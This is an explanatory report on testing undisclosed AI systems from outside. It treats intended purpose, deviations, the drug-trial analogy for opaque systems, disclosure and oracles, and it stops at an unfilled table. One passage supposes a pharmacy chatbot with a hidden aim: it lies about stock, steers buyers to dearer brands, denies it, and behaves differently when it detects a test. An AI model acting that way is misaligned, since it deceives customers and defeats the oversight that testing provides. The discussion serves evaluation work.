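# Behavioural testing of black-box AI systems: checking through language whether an undisclosed system does what it is meant to do

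## Black boxes, intended purpose and deviation

Behavioural testing of a black-box AI system means checking whether the system does what its provider intends by giving it inputs, usually questions or tasks in ordinary language, and judging the outputs. Testers rely on it when they cannot inspect the system's code, the numbers it learned in training or the data behind them. Most customers and many businesses that buy AI are in that position. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith observe in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) that market forces encourage companies with little in-house expertise to adopt systems when they can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Defenders of behavioural testing compare it with drug approval, which relies on trial results even when nobody knows how the drug works.

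In an invented example, a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. The supplier describes it as a tool for answering customers' questions about opening hours and stock. It should not advise anyone on doses, which customers should discuss with the pharmacist. The pharmacy wants to know whether the chatbot keeps to this, but can only type questions and read the replies.

### Language models and the products around them

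A chatbot of this sort runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities depend on adjustable values called weights, often billions of them. During training, developers withhold words from enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts the missing words well. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that nobody trains the model for a particular job at this stage. As it learns to predict words, the model forms an internal representation of language that is useful for many jobs. Further training can then adapt it to conversation or to a trade. A different firm can do this without knowing how the developer built the original, and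 without the developer knowing what the adapted version is for.

The pharmacy's customers use the model as part of a larger product. The supplier gives the model the same instructions before each conversation (such as "answer only questions about hours and stock"), connects it to the stock database, and perhaps adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a number of milligrams. Each of these changes the answers, so testing the model alone can make the product look better or worse than it is. Alamdari and colleagues therefore separate model-level from product-level safety. Users may find ways around a model's safety training, and what counts as acceptable behaviour depends on the product, the sector and the local law.

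The same question put twice may get two different answers, because the program usually draws each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The earlier conversation matters too. Alamdari and colleagues write the output at step *t* as

*o*ₜ = *M*(*i*₁, *o*₁, …, *i*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ),

where *M* is the system, the *i*'s are the inputs and the *o*'s the outputs so far. (With random draws, *M* gives a probability for each possible reply instead of a single reply.) "Can I have two?" is a stock question after a message about sun cream and may be a dose question after one about ibuprofen. A tester who sends only isolated messages never tries the second case.

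### Undisclosed systems and opaque systems

A black box is a system that a tester can study only through its inputs and outputs, without access to its source code, weights or architecture. White-box testing instead uses a model of the system's internals to choose tests (Sifakis, 2023, *Testing System Intelligence*).

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. This report calls a system undisclosed if its owner withholds the code, weights or training data from the tester, and opaque if nobody can yet explain its workings in full, even with everything disclosed.

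Either can occur without the other. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, predicts this as accurately as COMPAS. If a company sold such a list but kept the rules secret, judges and defendants would face a black box, even though anyone who saw the rules would quickly understand them. Suppose another company published every weight of a large neural network, the type of program that language models are. No one could tell from reading those numbers whether the model would give advice about doses. Researchers have tools for looking inside a network, though these fall well short of a full explanation. Sifakis's 2023 conclusion that testers could apply only black-box methods to neural networks is therefore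 too strong for testers who have the weights.

A contract or a court order can end secrecy, but opacity can be reduced only through research. Secrecy may conceal quite simple facts. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they could have seen it in a disclosed model. The pharmacy's chatbot is partly secret and partly opaque. Its standing instructions and filter might fill two pages of plain English that the supplier chooses not to show, while the model underneath is opaque to everyone, including its developer.

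Testing from outside also limits what a tester can conclude. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that race featured in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model. COMPAS may not use race at all beyond those correlations. Two programs can produce almost the same outputs through different calculations. The pharmacy can accept this limit to some extent, because it needs to know whether customers get dose advice. How the system calculates its replies matters to the pharmacy mainly for questions that nobody has tried yet.

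### Intended purpose

A tester needs a statement of what the system is for before calling an answer a fault. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", together with the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is, roughly, the firm that develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. Under the definition, the intended purpose is set out in the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. An outsider can read much of this without access to the system. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so if a provider offers a chatbot for stock enquiries, its skill at writing sonnets does not count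 towards its performance.

The same article uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that departs from the intended purpose but can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. A pharmacy's customers, for example, will ask its chatbot about doses even if the website tells them not to. The test should therefore include dose questions, although answering them isn't part of the chatbot's job.

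American law on medical devices has a similar notion but allows a wider range of evidence. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their statements, the design of the article or the circumstances in which they distribute it. Suppose the chatbot's supplier writes "not for dose advice" on every page but also builds in a dose calculator. The EU definition is based on the documents, whereas under the American rule the calculator itself would also count as evidence, provided that the chatbot was a medical device. However, a firm does not acquire a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use its device for something unapproved. Intended uses can also change after the first sale, as when a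 distributor sells the article for a purpose of its own and must then label it for that purpose.

Both definitions work well for a narrow product but help much less with a general assistant, which its provider may describe as useful for writing, study, work and almost anything else. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses (those for which the Act imposes extra requirements to protect health, safety and fundamental rights), the system's intended purpose would include them. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that general-purpose systems will count as high-risk unless their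 providers rule those uses out in all the relevant materials. However, the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the high-risk rules begin to apply only in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

The tester still does not know what to measure. Wang and colleagues compare the general assistant with a system built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. Evaluators of the scoring system know what it should predict, can define the range of inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's measurements. Evaluators of a general assistant lack these advantages, so they measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The link between those scores and real tasks is "often quite tenuous", and uneven ability weakens it further. *International AI Safety Report 2026*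 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

How broad a purpose looks also depends on who words it. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that "use case" has no fixed level of detail, so the same system may appear very general under one description and very narrow under another. If the pharmacy's supplier had written "helps our customers with their questions", dose advice, a deviation under the narrower wording, would arguably fall within the purpose and count as good service. The paper measures generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure even the pharmacy's chatbot is fairly general, since customers can type anything into it, and its purpose is narrow only because the supplier worded it narrowly.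 Wang and colleagues advise regulators to target uses rather than models. A tester given a vague purpose can similarly choose one use, write down what would count as success in it, and claim nothing about the rest.

### Four kinds of deviation

A deviation is behaviour that conflicts with the intended purpose. Deviations can arise in several ways, and a test that catches one kind may miss another.

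Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that the pharmacy opens on Sundays, when it does not. This is plain error, because the question was within the chatbot's remit and the answer was false. In 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case that Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning. The cause of an error may be the input data rather than the model. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information about each person, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ is about 0.73). An out-of-date stock list would also lead the pharmacy's chatbot to give false answers, and from outside this would look the same as a fault in the model.

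A system that acts outside its intended scope may still give a correct answer. Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen a six-year-old can take, and the chatbot replies with the figure from the leaflet. The supplier said the chatbot would not do this, and no pharmacist has asked about the child's weight or other medicines. A tester who marks answers only for accuracy would pass it. Some limits of scope concern the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. No single message breaks that rule, so a tester has to read the whole exchange to see the breach.

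An update can also change the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot declines every dose question in March. In April the supplier switches to a newer model or rewrites the standing instructions, and the chatbot starts answering such questions. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Many updates, including planned ones, fall outside that definition but can still alter the replies. The pharmacy may not hear about the April update, even though its March test results no longer describe the chatbot its customers are using.

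A hidden aim is the hardest to find. The chatbot might, for example, give accurate stock information except when a customer asks for a cheap generic medicine. It would then report the generic as sold out, suggest the expensive brand, and deny favouring certain products if asked. The supplier might have built this in deliberately, or it might have emerged from training without anyone intending it. The request for a generic is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches on the hidden behaviour, and a test without such a request will miss that behaviour. A single false "sold out" would also look like an ordinary error, so testers would have to notice the pattern. A trigger could even be some sign that a test is under way. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A system with a hidden aim could exploit this ability,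 though the ability does not prove that such an aim exists.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a finished product by checking that it meets its specification, the written list of what it must and must not do. They validate it by checking that it serves its purpose in use. The pharmacy's specification might require that every statement about stock agree with the database and that no reply state a dose. A tester could verify both by asking the chatbot several hundred questions and checking the replies against the database and the rule about doses. But suppose the database updates only at night. At four in the afternoon the chatbot says the cough syrup is in stock, as the database shows, and the customer arrives to find an empty shelf. The chatbot meets its specification but fails validation because the specification is at fault.

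Some computer scientists use "verification" more strictly. For Sifakis, it means examining all the behaviour that a model of the system describes, which can establish a claim such as "no reachable state is unsafe". Testing can only refute such claims. For example, a thousand proper refusals do not prove that a chatbot never states a dose, though a single stated dose would disprove it. Exhaustive testing from outside is possible only if a system keeps no memory and accepts a finite set of inputs, which rules out a chatbot that takes account of the whole conversation. For a black box, "verification" can therefore only have the looser meaning of checking sample behaviour against a specification.

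Sifakis doubts that even this can be rigorous for language models, because nobody has specified what relation should hold between a prompt and its response. The objection is strongest for general assistants. A narrow product has rules that its provider can state, and Alamdari and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, which gives "always" and "eventually" exact meanings and allows a computer to check a record of events against the rules. That check still depends on deciding which events took place. If the chatbot replies "the packet says two tablets", the logic can be used to work out what follows if this is dose advice, but not to decide whether it is.

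## The argument from drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Even careful marking of its chatbot's replies will not show the pharmacy how the model produces them. Doctors have long used some drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of substances called prostaglandins. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, and nobody is sure why it works. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used both drugs to argue that doctors may rely on AI systems that nobody can explain, provided careful tests show that they perform well.

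### London's argument

London was answering critics who want medical AI to give reasons for its recommendations, as they expect human experts to. Structural engineers can do this. They know how materials behave under load, can calculate whether a planned bridge will stand, and can explain to a client why a beam cannot be thinner. London starts from the premise that medicine often falls short of that standard because knowledge of causes in the body is so incomplete. Besides aspirin and lithium, London cites doctors' everyday judgement. Patients are often older or sicker than trial participants, so doctors adjust treatments by experience. They may not be able to say exactly how, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust them differently.

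London then argues that trial results often deserve more confidence than the theories meant to explain them. A series of trials refuted the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, which had long led surgeons to prefer radical mastectomy to smaller operations. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but investigators stopped one trial of beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the others. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials that companies run before applying for approval, fail there. Most of the drugs that failed had a plausible theory behind them.

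The next premise is that machine learning is opaque in much the same way. Developers can train a network on photographs of retinas, each labelled as healthy or diseased, until it labels new photographs accurately. They know how they trained it, but they cannot tell how the resulting model produces its labels. They did not give it a theory of eye disease, and the regularities it has learned may not be causal. London mentions a system that associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital. This association may help prediction, but a doctor cannot tell from it how to keep the patient from returning.

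London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, testing is a better ground for trust than explanation, and that a general demand for explanation could deprive patients of more accurate tools. London qualifies this conclusion by saying that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks on which testers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Testers should use several data sets from different settings, look for the circumstances in which accuracy breaks down, and compare the system with the best alternative in trials that measure patients' health. Auditing should continue after release.

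In a well-known case, researchers trained a system to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it ranked people with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, which is why more of them survive. Critics took the case as proof that doctors must be able to see inside a model and correct it. London replies that the system was right about the risk of death under the care patients usually received, but was the wrong tool for deciding who needs intensive care. His point about purpose is fair, but a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have passed the system. To find the problem from outside, a tester would have had to think of asthma and compare the system's predictions for records that differed in nothing else.

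### Why a randomised trial needs no mechanism

Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, discusses a question that enthusiasts for algorithms like to ask: would you choose a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations or a doctor who succeeds in 80%? The answer depends on where the figures come from, since the most difficult cases may have gone to the doctor. If so, the machine could be the worse choice for every patient despite its better average. Statisticians call this confounding, because the difficulty of the case affects both which treatment a patient gets and the outcome.

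A randomised trial deals with confounding by letting a lottery decide who gets what. Write *Y*(1) for how a patient would fare with a drug and *Y*(0) for how the same patient would fare with a dummy pill. Nobody can observe both. But if a lottery sets the treatment *T* (1 for the drug, 0 for the dummy), only chance can connect *T* with how ill the patients were to begin with. The average result in each group is then a fair estimate of how all the patients would have fared on that treatment. In symbols, with E standing for an average,

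E[*Y* | *T* = 1] − E[*Y* | *T* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

The left side is the difference between the groups, which researchers can measure, and the right side is the average effect of the drug. No term describes what the drug does inside the body.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 1,000 people with headaches to aspirin or a placebo, 500 to each. Two hours later, 300 people in the aspirin group are free of pain, against 200 in the placebo group. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 26, so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers must also keep patients and staff from knowing who took which pill, so that nobody can treat one group better or judge its recovery more generously. And they must name the main outcome in advance, so that they cannot measure fifty things and report only the one that came out well.

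The result is an average for patients like those in the trial, at the dose they took. The drug could still harm some of them.

The same reasoning applies to software, and a breast-screening trial has already randomised more than 80,000 women to compare readings by two people with readings by one person and an AI system. Most behavioural tests of a chatbot are not randomised trials. A tester who puts 500 questions to the pharmacy's chatbot and marks the replies has no random assignment and no comparison group, so the test gives a useful estimate of how often the chatbot is right but doesn't measure what difference it makes to customers. London recommends both kinds of test, but the success of drug trials supports randomised trials much more directly than it supports lists of questions.

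### How well the premises hold

Aspirin is a weak example of trials making up for ignorance of mechanism because, as Williamson (2019) points out in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, doctors were using it before anyone ran systematic comparative trials, and its effectiveness was arguably clear by then. Lithium is a better example. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* that its target in the body was still unknown, though they named an enzyme it inhibits as a strong candidate.

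Even so, ignorance about such drugs is usually partial. In *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says researchers have established that the antidepressants called SSRIs block the reuptake of serotonin, but not how this relieves depression. Aronson and colleagues show how much regulators and companies normally know by the time a drug is approved. Studies trace how the drug enters the body, spreads through it and leaves. Companies also routinely test whether new compounds affect one potassium channel in the heart, because drugs that block it can cause dangerous rhythms, and they abandon compounds that fail. Regulators therefore do approve some drugs without knowing how acting on the target produces the benefit, but it is misleading to say more generally that they approve drugs without knowing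 how the drugs work.

The claim that trials are often more reliable than theories has good support beyond London's own examples. Dalcetrapib raises HDL, so-called good cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have less heart disease, and biologists had a detailed account of why, in which HDL helps to clear cholesterol from artery walls. As Aronson and colleagues recount, a trial in 15,871 high-risk patients found that the drug raised HDL but did not reduce heart attacks and similar events. Researchers then found a gene that seemed to explain the failure. Patients with one version had 39% fewer events on the drug, and patients with another had 27% more. A follow-up trial in patients with the favourable version, published in 2022, did not find a statistically significant benefit.

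The failure rate in drug development is more ambiguous, since a drug may fail because its theory is false, because the dose was wrong or because the side effects were too severe. London concedes that a decade of failed Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid plaques may show that the theory is wrong or only that the plaques are hard to treat. Established theory also sometimes justifies rejecting a trial's result. Williamson discusses a randomised trial, published in 2001 as a provocation, in which someone prayed in 2000 for half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The patients prayed for had shorter stays. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer can alter the past, because nothing in established science would allow it.

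The argument's weakest premise is that drugs and neural networks are opaque in the same way. A drug may act through more molecules and reactions than anyone could follow, but its effect usually changes gradually with the dose, so pharmacologists can estimate the effect of a dose between two they have tested. Such estimates are less reliable for a neural network. London notes that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can greatly alter which features the model relies on. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses to answer "How many ibuprofen can I take?", that is some evidence that it will also refuse "My back is killing me, is a third one OK?", but much weaker evidence than a trial of 200 and 400 milligrams gives about the effect of 300.

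### The objection from mechanisms

London's argument seems to conflict with an influential thesis in the philosophy of medicine. Russo and Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that health scientists base causal claims on evidence of mechanisms as well as on statistics. Williamson later wrote that to establish that *A* causes *B*, one normally has to establish both that they are correlated after accounting for confounders and that some mechanism links them and can explain the correlation. The International Agency for Research on Cancer applied much the same standard to mobile phones. Two large studies linked the heaviest phone use with certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The agency judged chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not treat the causal link as established.

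Williamson replies that the thesis requires scientists to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details. If it did require the details, lithium would refute it. Williamson adds that trials alone can sometimes establish that a mechanism exists. Suppose that enough independent, well-run trials agree on a large effect. Their design rules out confounding, biased treatment and biased measurement, and their size rules out chance. Suppose also that researchers did not search through many outcomes for a positive result, that the correlation doesn't come from overlapping definitions, and that nothing in established science rules out a link. The remaining explanation is causation, and because the treatment came first, it must be the cause. Some mechanism must then exist, even if nobody can describe it.

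London can accept all of this, so the apparent conflict largely disappears, though the two still differ in emphasis. Williamson thinks that trials rarely meet all these conditions in practice, so evidence of mechanism from other sources usually matters. London warns that demanding explanations can harm patients, but ignoring a good explanation and demanding trials can harm them too. In the 1980s doctors had a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for newborn babies with failing lungs. They understood how it worked, and observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died.

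Some critics of the thesis hold that either kind of evidence can be enough. Evidence-based medicine ranks clinical trials above evidence of mechanism, and Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, describe it as still the dominant account among specialists in medical method. London's reliance on trials therefore has mainstream support.

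A more serious difficulty is that a result may not hold outside the group studied. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the finding is not evidence that it causes cancer in people. Aronson and colleagues give the example of enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors usually set its dose by total body weight, which works for the fairly lean patients who tend to enrol in trials. But lean body weight better predicts how fast the body clears the drug, so the same rule can give an obese patient a toxic dose. Doctors who know how the body clears enoxaparin can tell which difference between patients matters.

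London's answer would be to find and state the limits within which a system works. That is sound advice, but someone has to decide which limits to look for. Drug testers can use biology to identify likely factors, such as weight, age, kidney function and other medicines. Chatbot testers have to guess whether the language, the length of the conversation, the customer's tone or something less obvious will make a difference. They do have one advantage, because customers use exactly the same program the tester did if nobody has changed it, whereas no two patients are identical. Yet the same program may process different questions differently, so good replies to tested questions don't guarantee good replies to the rest.

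### The duty to explain and the case for interpretability

Some critics reject the comparison with lithium because doctors also owe their patients explanations. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't say how it steadies mood but can explain why it suits this patient, citing the diagnosis, the patient's age, the kind of people who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. The doctor can also say what would have changed the decision. If an opaque system recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation. The patient then cannot weigh the options properly, and may be less willing to put up with side effects. These critics would still allow doctors to use the system for suggestions that they can check, or for patients so ill that they have little to lose.

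London's partial reply is that doctors often decide by weighing many details they cannot report accurately, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. Patients may also care less about explanations than the critics assume. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, mention a study with citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. But the critics are right that the analogy has a gap. Lithium is a treatment, and a doctor decides who should take it. An AI system that recommends treatments takes over part of the doctor's role, and trials of lithium do not show that patients can do without reasons from whoever fills that role. The gap matters less for a chatbot that reports a pharmacy's stock levels, because a customer who asks whether the pharmacy has cough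 syrup needs a true answer and has little use for the reasoning behind it.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque medical AI altogether, but they deny that it settles which system to choose when a more understandable one is available. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models endanger patients. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be lethal.

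Part of their case is that an AI system will help nobody if doctors refuse to use it because they do not understand it. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. For the second group, knowing why the system had picked an area could matter more than its error rate.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that accurate output does not guarantee healthier patients. People misread probabilities, and experts in particular tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, more so if they find it opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do more good. London has a strong answer, having already called in 2019 for trials that measure patients' health. If the understandable system leads to better health in such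 a trial, it is the better system by London's own standard. The objection still applies to anyone who cites London in support of a system that has only scored well on labelled images.

Finally, they suggest that the choice may be unnecessary, citing Rudin's view, familiar from the COMPAS example, that simple models often match complex ones. Rudin's claim is most plausible for tables of meaningful data such as age and number of convictions. It doesn't help the pharmacy, because nobody has an easily understood program that converses as well as a large language model. Explanations added afterwards don't solve the problem either because, as Hatherley and colleagues say, they only approximate the model's calculation, and it may be unclear how closely. Mayo quotes two groups of medical researchers who conclude that regulators should rely on well-designed trials instead. One group cites the painkiller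 acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism is still disputed. Mayo would prefer to combine testing and explanation, using techniques for looking inside a model to probe it for faults.

### A prediction or a research strategy

Even if London's premises are true, it is unclear what they imply about AI. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski address this question using the work of Mary Hesse, a philosopher who studied analogies in science. Some analogies support predictions. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted several similarities between the Earth and other planets and thought it reasonable to suppose that those planets had living creatures too. In an analogy of this kind, one thing has properties *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, which come with a further property *p*₄. A second thing shares the first three, so we expect it to have *p*₄.

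On this reading, London argues that drug development and machine learning both work by finding associations (*p*₁), do so with little theory (*p*₂), and are opaque (*p*₃). Randomised trials can nevertheless establish what works in drug development (*p*₄), so they should be able to do the same for AI.

Ratti and Zuchowski find two faults in this reading. Reid compared objects, whereas London compares two complicated processes, and *p*₄ is a method of testing rather than an ordinary property of either. More importantly, *p*₄ doesn't follow from the three shared properties. We know from experience, not deduction, that trials work for drugs whose mechanism is unknown, so our similar ignorance of how AI systems work doesn't guarantee that trials will work for them too.

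This criticism of the analogy is correct, but London can avoid it. Random assignment balances the groups whatever the treatment is, so a randomised trial can show an AI tool's average effect without any analogy with drugs. The analogy is needed for the next step, assuming that the result will hold for other users, other questions and later dates. Drug regulators have ways of judging whether a result will hold more widely, and Ratti and Zuchowski ask what the equivalents would be for AI.

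They call an analogy generative if it suggests a way of investigating something without predicting what the investigation will find. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a message in a four-letter alphabet, the DNA bases, had to be translated into a twenty-letter alphabet, the amino acids. This gave biologists a new line of research and methods from other fields. Biologists have also learned much by studying parts of an organism separately, as if the organism were a machine, even though its parts depend on one another in ways that a machine's do not.

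Ratti and Zuchowski draw on a view of drug development that London worked out with the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman. On this view, a molecule becomes a treatment only together with information about how to use it, and London and Kimmelman call this package an intervention ensemble. Researchers vary the dose, timing, type of patient and so on until they find the values that give the best balance of benefit and risk, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. For AI, Ratti and Zuchowski propose a learning ensemble, which is a set of components that, within stated limits, lead a system to work reliably as intended. They take its contents from guidelines for reporting medical AI studies.

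| Ensemble | Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention ensemble (drugs) | Treatment | Dose, schedule, timing, other treatments given alongside, precautions |
| Intervention ensemble (drugs) | Population | How to diagnose the condition, who should and should not take the drug, age |
| Intervention ensemble (drugs) | Outcome | What the trial measures and for how long |
| Learning ensemble (AI) | Boundaries of reliability | Intended users, supporting hardware and software, source and quality of the data, any continued training |
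| Learning ensemble (AI) | Performance | Measures of success and the reasons for choosing them, trade-offs between kinds of error, the system's uncertainty about its outputs |
| Learning ensemble (AI) | Function | What the system produces, what purpose this should serve, evidence that it does serve it |

Each ensemble assures users that the drug or system works under the conditions its developers studied, and lets new users compare those conditions with their own. Suppose developers trained a system to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates and those symptoms become less common among infected people, the system will become less accurate. A hospital that knows when and where the training data were collected can anticipate this.

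The function dimension separates what a device does from what people want it for. A screwdriver turns screws, while its owner may want to hang a picture. The pharmacy's chatbot performed its function when it accurately reported what was in the stock database, but it did not serve its purpose, because the database was out of date. Purpose also affects how strict a test should be. A system whose diagnosis overrides all further reasoning needs a much lower error rate than one that offers a doctor a suggestion.

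Ratti and Zuchowski present their components as examples and leave a full list to later work. Most of their cases are systems with one medical task, whereas a general assistant would need a separate ensemble for each use. Their proposal is still more useful to a tester than merely observing that nobody knows how lithium works, because it specifies what to find out before relying on a test result.

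### From opaque systems to undisclosed ones

Only the developer knows several of the items in the learning ensemble. An outsider can measure performance and read the provider's account of the purpose, but cannot find out by asking questions what data the developer used, what software the system runs on or whether training continues. London's argument is about systems that nobody can explain, but suppliers who keep their systems secret may be tempted to use it too, so the rules on what drug makers may keep secret are relevant.

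Drug companies can keep very little from the regulator. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires an application for a new drug to describe in full its components, its composition, and the methods, facilities and controls used to make it. Aronson and colleagues describe some of the checks that this kind of knowledge makes possible. Companies store a product for, say, a year at 25 or 30°C, and for six months at 40°C, to see how fast it loses strength and whether it breaks down into anything harmful. Glyceryl trinitrate tablets, for example, need glass bottles with foil-lined caps, because they lose strength faster in contact with plastic. Even small changes in how a complex biological medicine is made can alter how it behaves in the body.

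Regulators know what lithium tablets contain and how the manufacturer makes them, even though nobody is sure why they steady mood. In the terms used earlier, lithium is opaque but not undisclosed. The comparison with drugs can therefore excuse a supplier for failing to explain how a model works, but not for withholding the standing instructions, the version of the model or the source of the training data.

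A supplier might rightly reply that a flawless trial of a secret pill would still show the average effect of the pills in that trial. But the regulator could not tell whether the next batch was the same, which patients might be allergic to it, or which other medicines it might interact with. It also could not use a shortcut that Aronson and colleagues describe. When a second company makes a new version of a known compound, regulators ask for less trial evidence if the active molecule is the same and the body handles both versions alike. Without knowing the composition, they would have to treat every new version as a new drug. The pharmacy is in the same position if its supplier does not disclose which system is behind the chatbot, because it cannot tell whether April's chatbot is the one it tested in March.

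Identifying a system doesn't require understanding it. A chemist can record a molecule's structure without knowing what it does in the brain, and an inspector with access to a model's files can compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A system can also be disclosed without being made public. Drug regulators keep trade secrets confidential, and patients take tablets without reading the manufacturing file because they rely on someone else having read it. The analogy therefore supports disclosure to a competent inspector, not necessarily to every customer. Like the patient, the pharmacy hasn't read the file, but in its case no inspector has read it either.

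FDA officials take a similar position on companies' use of AI in drug development. According to Pink Sheet, Tala Fakhouri of the agency's drug centre said that not all models have to be explainable, but that the agency wants to know about the training data, the methods and the reasons for choosing a technique. Hussein Ezzeldin, from its centre for biological products, said that a model nobody understands would be hard to accept as the only evidence, but easier to accept if other data agreed with it. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) favour making validation central to AI regulation where explanation is too difficult or costly. They too ask developers to document data sources, methods and limitations, and they warn that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque.

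The distinction also limits how far London's argument answers the critics of black boxes. Rudin lists cases in which black-box models contributed to wrongful denials of parole and poor bail decisions. Mayo suspects that many of these models were black boxes because they were proprietary, not because they were complex. If so, the comparison with lithium doesn't apply to those models, because someone could have explained them and chose not to.

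Even with full disclosure, a chatbot would be harder to test than a drug. A manufacturer cannot change an approved drug's formula without involving the regulator, and a drug has a limited range of doses and routes into the body. It also cannot detect that it is part of a trial.

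## Deciding whether an answer is a deviation

To test its chatbot, the pharmacy needs a way to decide which replies pass and which fail. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision an oracle. For a program that adds up a till receipt, the tester can work out the correct total on a calculator and compare it with the program's total. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, use the standard term "oracle problem" for cases where the correct output is hard to determine.

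A question answered in free text nearly always has more than one correct answer. "Yes, we do", "There are four left" and "It's on the shelf by the door" can all be correct answers to the same question about cough syrup. A program that compared them letter by letter with a single reference answer would mark at least two of them wrong. It might also rate "We have ibuprofen" and "We have no ibuprofen" as nearly identical. To avoid these errors, testers can specify what a correct answer must contain, check whether answers to related questions are consistent, apply formal rules to the whole conversation, or ask a person or another model to judge.

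### Reference answers and New York's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for people who run a business or want to start one. The city promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, on topics such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines, in its announcement *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023). The chatbot, part of the MyCity web portal, ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city published little else about how it worked. Outside testers had to treat it as a black box, but its purpose was unusually clear, and they could check many of its answers against the law.

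Five months later, journalists asked it questions and compared the replies with the law. They published the results in March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, an article in The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. Rosalind Black, a housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then ran her own test and got the last two answers in the table.

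| Question | Chatbot's answer | The rule |
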